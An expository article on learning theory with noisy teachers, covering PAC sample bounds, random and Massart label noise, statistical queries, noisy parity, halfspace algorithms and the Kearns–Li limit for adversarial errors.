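# Learning from a teacher who is occasionally wrong: exception rates and the error guarantees that survive them

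## Learning from independent examples, and what counts as a wrong teacher

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how many examples and how much computing time a learner needs before it can apply a rule correctly to new cases. In its basic model, a teacher labels every example correctly. In practice, annotators misread ambiguous cases, and sensors and labelling software fail. Since the mid-1980s, theorists have therefore also studied how a given proportion of wrong labels affects the guarantees that hold when every label is right. Under some assumptions about how the errors arise, the learner only needs more examples, while under others some error remains however many examples it receives. When the teacher also gives explanations, its mistakes can do more damage as the rule becomes more complex.

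The basic model dates from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming. Servedio's *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) introduces it with the example of a child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog, and after enough pictures the child can recognize dogs without help.

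In mathematical terms, the pictures are *examples*, drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. The adult's notion of a dog is the *concept*, a rule that gives every possible example a label. The learner knows only that the concept belongs to some class of candidate rules. After n labelled examples, it must choose a rule, which is then tested on a fresh example from the same distribution. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has error at most α. This is why the model is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

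Servedio explains why a learner must be allowed both some error and some chance of failure. Some corner cases are so rare that they may never turn up in the sample, so the learner cannot be expected to reach zero error. The learner may also draw a very unrepresentative sample, so it cannot be certain of success. The restriction to a class of candidate rules is also needed, because if a fresh coin toss decided each label, no learner could predict the next one.

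### The price when every label is right

Suppose that the class contains N rules, the concept among them, and that the teacher makes no errors. The learner picks any rule that fits all the labelled examples. It then needs no more than

n = (1/α) · ln(N/δ)

examples. The proof takes a few lines, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) set it out in much this way. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds α. A bad rule agrees with the teacher on one random example with probability below 1 − α, and so on n independent examples with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−αn). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits the whole sample is at most N·e^(−αn). Set this equal to δ, solve for n, and the formula follows.

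Suppose each rule is a list of conditions over ten yes-or-no features, such as "has fur and does not fly". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 312 examples are enough. With twenty features, there are about 3.5 billion rules, but the number of examples rises only to 532. Reducing the error has a larger effect. With ten features, an error of at most 1% requires 1,560 examples.

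For classes that contain infinitely many rules, ln N is infinite, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is used instead. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "heavier than w kilograms" have dimension 1, because changing w can give a single animal either label, but no choice of w accepts the lighter of two animals and rejects the heavier. Rules of the form "between v and w kilograms" have dimension 2, since no such rule accepts the lightest and heaviest of three animals and rejects the middle one.

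Blumer and colleagues (1989) brought this idea, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had developed for pattern recognition, into Valiant's model. If d is the VC dimension, the sample size grows roughly as (d + ln(1/δ))/α, and a class is learnable under every distribution exactly when d is finite. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, with unlimited computing time, the same condition determines which classes are learnable even when an adversary corrupts some of the examples. The corruption does lower the attainable accuracy.

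### A teacher who is wrong one time in twenty

If the teacher is wrong on 5% of examples, about 16 of the 312 examples above will carry a wrong label, and the chance that all 312 labels are right is about one in nine million. The proof relied on the learner picking a rule that fits every example. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) points out that the class may now contain no such rule. If the class is rich enough to contain one, the situation is hardly better, because that rule also fits the errors.

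The damage from a teacher's errors depends on more than how often they occur. Servedio describes a procedure for learning lists of conditions that starts with every possible condition and removes any that a positive example violates. If the concept is "has fur and gives milk", one lizard labeled "mammal" removes both conditions, and the procedure has no step that restores them. A dog labeled "not a mammal" does no harm, because the procedure uses only positive examples.

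An *exception* is an example on which the teacher's label, or explanation if there is one, contradicts the intended concept or the agreed form of feedback. The *exception rate*, ε, is the probability that a random example is an exception, and k is the number of exceptions in a particular sample. In a sample of n = 1,000 examples with ε = 5%, k is about 50, though chance will often move it to 40 or 60. Older papers usually write η or β for the exception rate and use ε for the learner's target accuracy, so ε can mean different things in formulas from different papers.

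### Wrong by whose labels?

When the teacher is sometimes wrong, "the learner's error" can mean two things. *Concept error* is the probability that the learner's rule disagrees with the intended concept. *Observed error* is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher's label, whether or not that label is correct. Diochnos calls the first "risk" and the second "disagreement rate".

Concept error and observed error can rank learners in opposite orders. Suppose the teacher mislabels 5% of examples. A student who has learned the concept perfectly has a concept error of zero and an observed error of 5%. A student who reproduces every label the teacher would give, including the wrong ones, has an observed error of zero and a concept error of 5%. The learner can estimate only the observed error, because all its labels come from the teacher.

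How far apart can they be? Whenever the learner's rule disagrees with the concept, either the rule disagrees with the teacher's label or the teacher's label disagrees with the concept. The second happens with probability at most ε. So

concept error ≤ observed error + ε,

and the same argument with the roles exchanged gives observed error ≤ concept error + ε. This is the triangle inequality, with disagreement as the distance. A rule with observed error ε + α may therefore have a concept error as high as 2ε + α.

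For the 5% teacher and α = 1%, an observed error of 6% is compatible with any concept error from 1% to 11%. If the concept error is 1%, the rule is right on every example the teacher gets wrong, which accounts for 5 points of disagreement, and wrong on a further 1% of examples, where the teacher is right. If it is 11%, the rule reproduces all the teacher's errors and is also wrong on 6% of examples where the teacher is right. The inequality favours neither end, and only an assumption about how the teacher's errors arise can narrow the range. If they are random label flips, the concept error is close to 1%.

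*Excess error*, the α in these formulas, is how far the learner's error exceeds a benchmark. Some papers use the error of the best rule in the class as the benchmark, and others use the exception rate. If the concept is in the class, the best observed error is at most ε, because the concept itself achieves that, but another rule may achieve less. For example, suppose the concept is "has fur", bats make up 5% of the examples, and the teacher labels every bat a bird but is otherwise right. The rule "has fur and does not fly" can then match the teacher's labels perfectly. A learner who minimizes observed error will prefer that rule and be wrong about every bat.

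Much of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from these different measures of error. Diochnos mentions an algorithm for halfspaces, which are rules that divide a space with a flat boundary. It guarantees an error of at most ε + α when each label has a probability of at most ε of being flipped. For the 5% teacher, with α at 1%, that bound is 6%, compared with 1% under a theorem that guarantees error α. Part of the difference arises because the halfspace guarantee limits observed error, which can be 5% even for the intended concept, while the standard criterion for learning from noisy labels limits concept error.

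Another measure of error is the *mistake bound*, the largest number of wrong predictions that a learner can make over a whole sequence of examples. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, use one for a teacher who gives explanations. They count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the teacher's label, so a learner who followed the intended rule from the start would still make k mistakes if the teacher gave k wrong labels.

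### The questions that separate the models

Once results are compared using the same measures, the remaining differences lie in what they assume about the teacher. The most important assumption is how the examples that go wrong are picked. Diochnos uses the word "noise" only when chance picks them, with each example independently becoming open to change with probability ε. An opponent may decide what to do with those examples but cannot choose which ones they are. In what he calls poisoning, the opponent can change a limited number of examples and also chooses which ones. If wrong labels on 5% of a large sample are concentrated in one region, they can outnumber the correct labels there even when the region holds almost 10% of the examples.

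It also matters whether an error changes only the label or the whole example. If a teacher only mislabels pictures, the mix of pictures stays the same. An opponent who can also replace the pictures can repeatedly show one rare animal under the wrong name until its false labels outnumber the true ones.

Blanc and colleagues compare "malicious" noise, where the adversary may replace examples picked at random, with "nasty" noise, where the adversary sees the entire clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number of examples the adversary can replace has the same binomial distribution in both cases, but letting the adversary choose them roughly doubles the smallest error that a learner with a deterministic rule can guarantee.

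A teacher who explains its labels can also get the explanations wrong. In *discriminative feature feedback*, which Dasgupta and Sabato study, the learner justifies each prediction with an earlier example. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that distinguishes the two examples, as stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) therefore represents a teacher as two functions, one that labels and one that explains, and does not require exception rounds to be consistent with them. When the label is correct but the feature is misleading, the round does not add to the gap between observed and concept error, because only wrong labels create that gap, but the learner may still build a bad rule from the feature.

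| Model | Which examples go wrong | What can be wrong | What the errors can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Chance decides, at one rate throughout | The label, always flipped | Nothing |
| Massart noise | Chance decides, at a rate that varies by example but stays below a cap under 1/2 | The label, always flipped | The example, so that hard cases can attract more errors |
| Malicious label noise | Chance gives the opportunity | The label, as the adversary likes | Earlier examples and earlier corruptions |
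| Malicious noise | Chance gives the opportunity | The whole example | Earlier examples and earlier corruptions |
| Nasty noise | The adversary decides | The whole example | The entire clean sample |
| Feature feedback with exceptions | At most k examples in any order, or a share ε of independent draws | The label, the explanation or both | Anything, within the limit on exceptions |

In all of these settings, it matters whether the learner knows the exception rate. Many algorithms take an upper bound on the rate as an input, and Dasgupta and Sabato's worst-case algorithm needs a bound on k. Diochnos shows that the learner can work out a usable bound from the data when the flips are random. In other settings, a guarantee that requires the rate is less useful to someone who has no idea how reliable the teacher is.

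### Slips and platypuses

The definition of an exception covers both wrong labels and correct labels that contradict a simple rule, and both add to ε in the same way. A teacher who calls a cow a reptile has made a mistake. Calling a platypus a mammal is correct, but it still counts as an exception if the simple rule includes "mammals do not lay eggs". Dasgupta and Sabato have this second kind in mind when they give the penguin and the platypus as examples of exceptions, corner cases that defy simple rules.

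Slips and exceptions call for different treatment. If slips are independent, the learner can ask about the same cow three times and take the majority answer, which cuts an error rate of 5% to about 0.7%. Asking again about the platypus gives the same answer, which is correct. Memorising helps with exceptions but not with slips. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) analyses learners that run an ordinary algorithm, store the exceptions in the sample and use each one to correct predictions on similar inputs. Every label in that setting is correct, so storing exceptions is useful. A learner who stored a slip, such as a cow labelled as a reptile, would repeat the error on similar animals.

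Making the rule complicated enough to cover every exception does not always solve the problem either. Dasgupta and Sabato divide a concept into components, groups of examples with the same label, and prove that a concept with a single component can need more components than there are features if it must fit its exceptions exactly. A learner who accepts the platypus as an exception keeps the simple rule but has a higher observed error, which is the error that matters when the unusual label is true. With the teacher who is wrong 5% of the time, the exceptions are mistakes and the intended concept has the right label, so the learner should keep the concept error low.

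## Label errors made by chance, 1988 to 2026

When the teacher's errors occur purely by chance, the learner can still find the intended concept, but it needs more examples. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, gave the first analysis of this case in learning theory. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by watching colleagues search every traveller's luggage. Sometimes a search misses a stash, or an honest traveller has someone else's contraband in his bag. Travellers are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, independently of the traveller and the other labels.

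They require ε to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information, and above it they match the opposite of the concept more often than the concept. The model fits a setting in which a reliable process picks the examples and a separate, fallible one labels them, but not a noisy transmission line, which can corrupt the example as well as its label.

### Why the rule with the fewest disagreements still wins

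Take a rule whose concept error is e. It disagrees with the teacher's label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − ε), or the rule is right and the coin flipped the label, which has probability (1 − e)ε. The multiplication is legitimate because the coin ignores the example. Adding the two gives

observed error = ε + (1 − 2ε) · concept error.

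The concept has an observed error of exactly ε, and no rule has less. Ranking rules by observed error also ranks them by concept error, because the flips only multiply the differences between rules by 1 − 2ε. With the 5% teacher, a rule that is wrong about 1% of examples has an observed error of 5.9%, against 5% for the concept. With a teacher who is wrong 40% of the time, the figures are 40.2% and 40%. Under the 5% teacher, an observed error of 6% means a concept error of 1.1% if the flips are random, compared with anywhere from 1% to 11% if nothing is assumed about which examples the teacher gets wrong.

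The learner's strategy follows directly: collect enough examples and choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. To see how many are enough, call a rule bad if its concept error exceeds α. Its observed error is then at least s = α(1 − 2ε) above the concept's. A bad rule can win only if the concept does unusually badly on the sample, with a disagreement rate above ε + s/2, or if some bad rule does unusually well and falls to that level or lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes strays by s/2 in a given direction to e^(−ns²/2). If that is at most δ/(2N) for each of the N rules, the total chance of failure is at most δ. Solving for n gives

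n = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (α²(1 − 2ε)²).

For a million rules, a concept error of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 432,000 examples with the 5% teacher and 8.75 million with the 40% teacher. Without label errors, the formula from the previous section gives about 1,700.

### How much of that price is due to the errors

Setting ε to zero in the new formula still leaves 350,000 examples, so the increase from 1,700 comes almost entirely from the method of proof. The proof requires a separate estimate of each rule's error, accurate to within about half a percentage point, and that precision takes a number of examples proportional to 1/α². The learner needs much less precision because it only has to determine which of two rules is better, and the two score the same on every example where they agree.

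That leaves the examples on which a bad rule and the concept disagree. There, each correct label is a point for the concept and each flipped label a point for the bad rule, so the bad rule can draw level only if at least half of those labels are wrong. In a sample of 3,000, a rule with a concept error of 1% disagrees with the concept on about 30 examples. The 5% teacher will mislabel one or two of them, and the bad rule needs 15. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability of such lopsided counts, puts the chance at no more than e^(−nα(1 − 2√(ε(1−ε)))). It follows that

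n = ln(N/δ) / (α(1 − 2√(ε(1−ε))))

examples are enough. At ε = 0 this is exactly the error-free formula.

| Exception rate | Examples needed, estimating each rule separately | Examples needed, comparing rules where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 350,000 | 1,700 |
| 5% | 432,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 972,000 | 8,400 |
| 40% | 8.75 million | 83,000 |

*A million rules, concept error at most 1%, 95% confidence.*

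By this count, the learner needs 1.8 times as many examples from the 5% teacher as from a perfect one. For the lists of conditions over ten features, the number of examples needed for a 5% error with 99% confidence rises from 312 to 553. Both columns still grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)² when ε approaches one half. No method can avoid this growth entirely, because the labels become nearly random.

Angluin and Laird mention a tighter bound than their own, from Laird's 1987 thesis, which depends on 1/α instead of 1/α². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends Laird's result to infinite classes. At an exception rate of 1/2 − Δ, minimising disagreements needs on the order of d/(αΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Random flips therefore do not change which classes are learnable.

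### When nobody has told the learner the exception rate

The learner can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements without knowing ε. *Label Noise* (2024) extends this observation beyond uniform flips. It shows that minimising observed error as if every label were right comes close to the best guarantee possible for any method in its setting. It also reports that a linear classifier that ignores the noise achieved state-of-the-art results on a data challenge with noisy labels. That classifier used features learned without labels, so the result does not isolate the effect of ignoring the noise.

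The exception rate, ε, matters for deciding when to stop collecting examples. Angluin and Laird estimate it with a sequence of guesses. The learner first supposes that ε is at most 1/4 and checks whether some rule disagrees with clearly less than 1/4 of the labels. If none does, it raises the guess to 3/8, then to 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample each time. The test works because the smallest observed error rate among the rules in the class is ε.

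Diochnos calculates sample sizes for the rounds. For a million rules and 95% confidence, the first round takes about 580 examples, and the learner stops if some rule disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of the labels. With the 5% teacher, the concept will almost always pass this test, so the learner stops with an upper bound of 25%. A learner that plans for 25% errors collects about 12,500 examples for the task in the table, four times what it would need if it knew the rate was 5%. Each further round takes roughly four times as many examples as the one before. The procedure can still return a bound that is too low if some rule does far better on the sample than it would overall.

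### Finding the rule without trying them all

These counts don't measure computing time. A million rules are easy to check one by one, but twenty yes-or-no features gave 3.5 billion lists of conditions, and each extra feature triples that number.

Angluin and Laird prove that finding the list with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete, even when conditions can only require features, not forbid them. The proof encodes vertex cover, a known hard problem in which one must choose at most c points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Each point becomes a feature, with one positive example that a list gets wrong if it requires that feature. Each link becomes a negative example that a list rejects only if it requires at least one of the link's two endpoints. The sample repeats each negative example so often that getting it wrong is never worthwhile. A list with at most c disagreements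 then exists exactly when the network has a cover of at most c points, so a fast method that always found the best list would also solve vertex cover quickly.

But the sample in this proof is contrived, and a learner who faces random flips needs only a rule with a small concept error, not the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird find such a rule by testing the conditions one at a time. Suppose the concept is "mammal" and the learner is testing the condition "gives milk". It looks only at animals that do not give milk. If the condition belongs to the concept, none of them is a mammal, and the teacher calls them mammals only by mistake, 5% of the time. To test "lives on land", the learner looks only at sea animals. If one in fifteen of them is a mammal, the teacher will call about 11% of them mammals. The learner keeps the conditions for which this percentage is close to the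 lowest it sees and drops those for which it is clearly higher.

A single mislabelled lizard only slightly changes a percentage here, whereas in the noise-free procedure it could permanently delete a correct condition. With twenty features, the method tests 40 conditions instead of 3.5 billion rules. It also handles k-CNF formulas, in which each condition may be a choice among up to k alternatives, such as "has fur or has whiskers". Conditions that hardly any example violates need no test, since including or omitting them barely changes the error.

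### Learning from averages only

The condition-by-condition method works despite noise because it relies on percentages. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) generalized this approach. In its model, the learner does not see individual examples. It can only query the probability that a random example and its correct label have some property, such as the probability that an animal lives in the sea and is a mammal, and it receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. Any algorithm that can learn from such answers without requiring an unreasonably small τ also works with randomly flipped labels, because the learner can estimate the answers from the noisy sample.

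The reconstruction goes as follows.

1. Divide the possible examples into those for which the label affects the answer and those for which it does not. For the question about mammals in the sea, the label matters only for sea animals, since a land animal never counts. The noisy sample is good enough for this step because the examples themselves are intact.

2. Measure how often the property holds with the teacher's labels. Suppose 30% of animals live in the sea and 2% are mammals that live in the sea. The teacher correctly labels 95% of those mammals and wrongly calls 5% of the other sea animals mammals, so the measured frequency is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 28% = 3.3%.

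3. Subtract what the flips would contribute if the property never held, and stretch the result back to its true scale. Here that is (3.3% − 0.05 × 30%) / 0.9 = 2%, the right answer.

Written out in general, if P is the true probability, P′ the noisy one, p the share of examples for which the label matters, and q the probability that the property holds on an example for which the label is irrelevant, then

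P = (P′ − εp − 2εq) / (1 − 2ε).

Without the correction, the frequencies can be badly misleading. If 60% of animals give no milk and none of those is a mammal, the teacher's labels produce a frequency of 3% for "gives no milk and is a mammal". That is almost the same as the 3.3% for sea mammals, although the true frequencies are 0% and 2%.

Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 1.1 for the 5% teacher and 5 for the 40% teacher. The required sample size therefore grows as 1/(τ²(1 − 2ε)²). If ε is unknown, the learner runs the algorithm once for each value in a fine grid and keeps the rule that disagrees least with a fresh noisy sample. The identity relating observed error to concept error guarantees that the chosen rule is a good one.

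Kearns found that practically every class with a known efficient algorithm also had one that used only averages, though the conversion could take some work. Haussler's algorithm learned lists of conditions in which only k of n features matter, and it discarded a feature as soon as one positive example contradicted it. Kearns's version instead estimated how often such contradictions occur. The sample it needs still grows only with the logarithm of n, but the dependence on k goes from linear to cubic. Jackson (2001) later proved in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* that algorithms built this way are not always the most efficient possible.

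The method also works when the exception rate changes from one example to the next, perhaps because the teacher gets tired or a sensor fails for an hour, as long as the average rate stays below one half and the changes do not depend on which examples come up. Kearns shows that the learner can shuffle the sample and then proceed almost as if every label had the same chance of being wrong, so a burst of fifty consecutive errors is no worse than fifty scattered ones. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, whereas with adversarial errors the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on any learner's error.

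### Parity, the class that escapes

This approach does not work for parity rules, a simple class. A parity rule is defined by a subset of n yes-or-no features, and it answers "yes" when an odd number of the features in that subset are present. With correct labels, the rule is easy to learn because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and solving somewhat more than n of these equations reveals the subset.

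Solving the system requires adding equations together, which compounds the label errors. The sum of j labels is right when an even number of them are wrong, which has probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^j)/2. If the teacher is wrong 5% of the time, a sum of fifty labels is right 50.3% of the time, barely better than a guess.

Averages don't help the learner either. Kearns assumes that the parity rule is chosen at random and that all combinations of features are equally likely. Any fixed question then has almost the same answer for nearly every rule, and the variance of the answer across rules is at most 1/2^(n+2) for n features. With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.001, one reply can rule out at most about one parity in 5 × 10²⁴. Nearly all the rules therefore remain possible after any feasible number of questions, and since any two different parities disagree on half of all examples, the learner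 can't tell what to predict.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities over 100 features, and by the count in the table's last column, about 13,000 examples from the 5% teacher provide enough information to get within 1% of the right one. But nobody knows a fast way to search that many rules, and cryptographers have built schemes on the conjecture that none exists.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found an algorithm that learns parities from noisy labels in slightly less than exponential time. If the parity depends only on the first few features, roughly log n · log log n of them, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. These parities were the first class known to be efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not from averages. So a proof that no statistical query algorithm can do a task efficiently is evidence, but not proof,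 that the task is hard. Most hardness results for the next kind of noise are of this type.

### When some examples are harder than others

Real teachers mislabel some examples more often than others. Most people label a Labrador correctly but hesitate over a blurred photograph of a wolf. If the rates differ too freely, minimising disagreements fails, as Angluin and Laird show with a domain of two examples. The concept labels both positive. The first makes up 10% of draws and has its label flipped 60% of the time; the second makes up 90% and has its label flipped 48% of the time. The average exception rate is 49.2%, still below one half. But a rule that labels only the first example negative has an observed error of 47.2%, so the learner will choose it over the concept.

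The culprit is the 60%. Massart noise, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, excludes such cases. Every example x has its own flip rate ε(x), unknown to the learner, and all of these rates stay at or below a cap c, which is itself below one half. The exception rate ε is the average of ε(x), so it can be much smaller than the cap. Whenever a rule departs from the concept on an example, it now loses at least 1 − 2c in expected agreement with the teacher. Hence

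concept error ≤ (observed error − ε) / (1 − 2c),

and the concept again has the lowest observed error.

In 1988 Sloan gave an equivalent description. An adversary gains control of each label independently with probability c, and may then flip it or leave it alone, depending on the example. If the adversary flips a controlled label with probability ε(x)/c, the flip rate is exactly ε(x). Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* that the resulting difficulty is odd, because compared with random flips at rate c, the adversary can only correct labels, which should help the learner. But the corrections make the flip rate vary between examples, and many algorithms depend on a uniform rate. Kearns's formula, for instance, subtracts a known, constant share of flips, which doesn't exist here.

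With unlimited computing time, the learner loses nothing by this. The argument that compared a bad rule with the concept only where they disagree still works, with c in place of ε, because lower flip rates make it harder for the bad rule to fit the labels as well as the concept does. Suppose the 5% teacher is always right about three quarters of the examples and wrong 20% of the time about the hard quarter. The average is still 5%, but the cap is 20%, so the table's 20% row applies, and 8,400 examples are enough for a concept error of 1%. Because of the cap, the sample size grows only as 1/α, whereas learners with no assumption about the errors generally need 1/α².

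Tsybakov noise gives a sample-size rate between the two. It drops the cap and lets flip rates come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few examples have such rates. Formally, the probability that ε(x) is within t of one half must be at most A·t^(a/(1−a)), for some constant A and an exponent a between 0 and 1. The sample size needed for an excess observed error of α then grows roughly as 1/α^(2−a). When a is close to 1, examples with flip rates near one half are very rare, and the sample-size rate approaches that of Massart noise. When a is close to 0, the condition places almost no restriction on flip rates, and the sample-size rate is close to 1/α².

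### Halfspaces and the price of computing time

For most of this period, theorists did not know whether any algorithm could exploit the cap in a reasonable time. They concentrated on halfspaces and often assumed a *margin*, meaning that every example has length at most 1 and lies at least γ from the concept's flat boundary. With correct labels, the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s learns such a halfspace from about 1/(γ²α) examples. Efficient algorithms for random flips at a uniform rate followed in the 1990s. For Massart noise, whether an efficient algorithm could achieve even a weak guarantee remained an open question from the 1980s until 2019, according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025).

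The algorithm of 2019, by Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, reaches an observed error of c + α in polynomial time. It scores a candidate boundary on each example by

(1 if the prediction differs from the label, otherwise 0, minus c) × distance from the boundary.

The expected score is proportional to ε(x) − c, which is never positive, if the candidate is right about an example, and to 1 − ε(x) − c, which is always positive, if it is wrong. Multiplying by the distance makes the score a convex function of the boundary's position, so an algorithm can minimise it by repeatedly adjusting the boundary to lower the score. It also lets examples far from the boundary dominate the score, so the learner may neglect those nearby. The 2019 algorithm deals with this by dividing the space into regions and fitting a different boundary in each, so its final rule is not a halfspace.

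If the flip rate is uniform, then c equals ε, and a guarantee of c + α is within α of the best observed error. The guarantee is much weaker for the teacher with the hard quarter, where the best observed error is 5% but the bound with α = 1% is 21%. A rule that gets every hard example wrong, and another 1% of examples, has an observed error of exactly 21% and a concept error of 26%. The theorem does not rule out the algorithm returning such a rule, although the algorithm may well do better on real data.

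There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite several papers from 2022 to that effect, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the evidence as it applies to algorithms that use statistical queries, including their own. The obstacle seems to be that the learner doesn't know which labels are unreliable. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) shows that, under a broad range of noise models, a learner that also knows the flip rates can efficiently come within α of the best observed error in every class learnable from statistical queries. A teacher who could accurately say how sure they are of each label, such as 80%, would remove this obstacle.

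### Two algorithms from 2025

Once researchers accepted c + α as the target, they turned to reducing the number of examples needed. Algorithms up to 2020 needed on the order of 1/(γ⁴α³) examples, because they repeatedly focused on a region that might contain only a share α of the data and discarded the rest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues and, independently, Diakonikolas and Zarifis reduced this to about 1/(γ²α²). For a margin γ of 0.1 and α = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number falls from ten billion to one million.

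Both groups divide each example's score by its distance from the current boundary, so that nearby examples count as much as distant ones. An example almost on the boundary would then get a very large weight, which the margin γ limits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their version the Perspectron. It goes through the examples one at a time and shifts the boundary a little toward agreement with each label. The shift is proportional to 1 − c if the current boundary disagrees with the label, and to c if it agrees. With a cap of 20%, a disagreement therefore counts four times as much as an agreement. With a cap of zero, only disagreements move the boundary, as in the old perceptron.

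The subtitle of their paper, "Massart is No Harder than Random", is right in the sense that, for a target error of c + α, the best known figure for efficient algorithms is also about 1/(γ²α²) when all labels flip at the same rate. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that the 1/α² is unavoidable even with uniform flips, although a learner with unlimited computing time needs only 1/α. A target of c + α is the best anyone can do with uniform flips, but it can be several times the best possible error with Massart noise, as the hard quarter showed.

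### Checking the assumptions

Learners can do better than c + α if they know something about the distribution of the examples. When the examples follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions (d now counts coordinates) and the boundary passes through the centre, efficient algorithms come within α of the best observed error. If the boundary doesn't pass through the centre, the running time rises to about d^(log(1/α)), which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Statistical query lower bounds match this running time.

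All of this depends on assumptions that a learner usually cannot take for granted. If the examples are not Gaussian, or some flip rates exceed the cap, the algorithm will still output a rule, but the rule may be worthless. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that can instead reject the data. If it accepts, then with high probability its rule's observed error is within α of the lowest that any halfspace can achieve on the data, however they were produced. If the assumptions hold, it will rarely reject. Earlier work had done this under Massart noise only for boundaries through the centre.

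The algorithm first finds a candidate boundary with an existing method and then looks for signs that another halfspace would do better. Because testing every other halfspace would take far too long, it divides the space into thin layers parallel to the candidate boundary and checks that the number of examples in each layer, and simple averages over them, are close to what a Gaussian distribution would give. It then checks that the labels agree with the candidate often enough throughout each layer, using low-degree polynomials in place of all the regions where another halfspace might differ.

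This guarantee requires a running time of roughly d raised to a power of log(1/α). The exponent also grows as 1/(1 − 2c)², so the running time is much longer when the cap c is close to one half. Raising the cap from 5% to 40% multiplies that factor in the exponent by about 20. The same paper proves a lower bound for statistical query algorithms with nearly the same dependence on the cap, but this bound does not apply to learners that skip the check.

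## Errors chosen by an adversary, 1985 to 2026

The guarantees for random flips and Massart noise hold only because chance limits which labels go wrong. An adversary who chooses the errors can prevent the learner from reaching the intended concept, however many examples it collects. Valiant introduced the standard model of such an adversary, called *malicious noise*, in 1985, a year after his model of error-free learning. With probability 1 − ε, each example the learner receives is drawn from the usual distribution and correctly labelled. Otherwise, the adversary can choose both the picture and its label. The adversary knows the concept, the distribution and everything the learner has done so far, and has unlimited computing power.

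In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (presented in 1988, with a full version in 1993), Kearns and Li were concerned with ordinary faults, such as a teacher who is occasionally wrong or an unreliable transmission line. They argued that such errors may be rare but still corrupt the data in unpredictable ways, so it is unsafe to assume they follow a simple pattern. A guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for accidental errors at the same rate. Valiant suspected that learning with adversarial errors was feasible only at very low error rates, and Kearns and Li proved that the rate must stay below the learner's target error.

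### One picture that the learner can never settle

Suppose that a single photograph of a seal makes up a share p of all draws. Two concepts agree about every other picture, but one counts the seal as a mammal and the other does not. Whichever concept the teacher intends, the adversary uses every opportunity to show the seal with the wrong label. The learner then sees the seal correctly labelled with probability (1 − ε)p and wrongly labelled with probability ε. If

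(1 − ε)p = ε,

both labels turn up equally often, and samples look the same under either concept. More examples do not help. A learner that must settle on one label for the seal will, for at least one of the two concepts, choose the wrong one at least half the time. Its rule then has a concept error of p = ε/(1 − ε).

For the 5% teacher, that is 5.26%. In 1,000 examples, the learner sees about 50 seals labelled "mammal", 50 labelled "not a mammal" and 900 other pictures. If the teacher's errors were random flips, only about one seal in twenty would be mislabelled, and the majority label would be correct.

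Kearns and Li state the result as a limit on the exception rate. To guarantee an error of at most α, they show, a learner needs

ε < α/(1 + α).

This is the same bound, since solving α = ε/(1 − ε) for ε gives α/(1 + α). A target error of 5% requires an exception rate below 4.76%, so the teacher with a 5% exception rate is slightly over the limit. Their proof uses four examples instead of the seal argument's one because their learner draws positive and negative examples from separate sources and must do well on both.

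The learner can get arbitrarily close to this lower bound by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If the adversary supplies 50 of 1,000 examples, the intended concept disagrees with at most those 50, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most 50. In the worst case, all 50 disagreements are on the 950 genuine examples, which again gives an error of 50/950, or 5.26%. If the class has finite VC dimension and the sample is large enough, the error on the genuine examples is close to the concept error.

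Getting very close to the error floor takes many examples. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) that a learner needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the target error rate, d is the VC dimension, and Δ is the distance between the exception rate and the limit α/(1 + α). Ignoring constants, a target of 6% with the 5% teacher takes about 1,400 + 150d examples, and a target of 5.5% takes about 12,000 + 470d.

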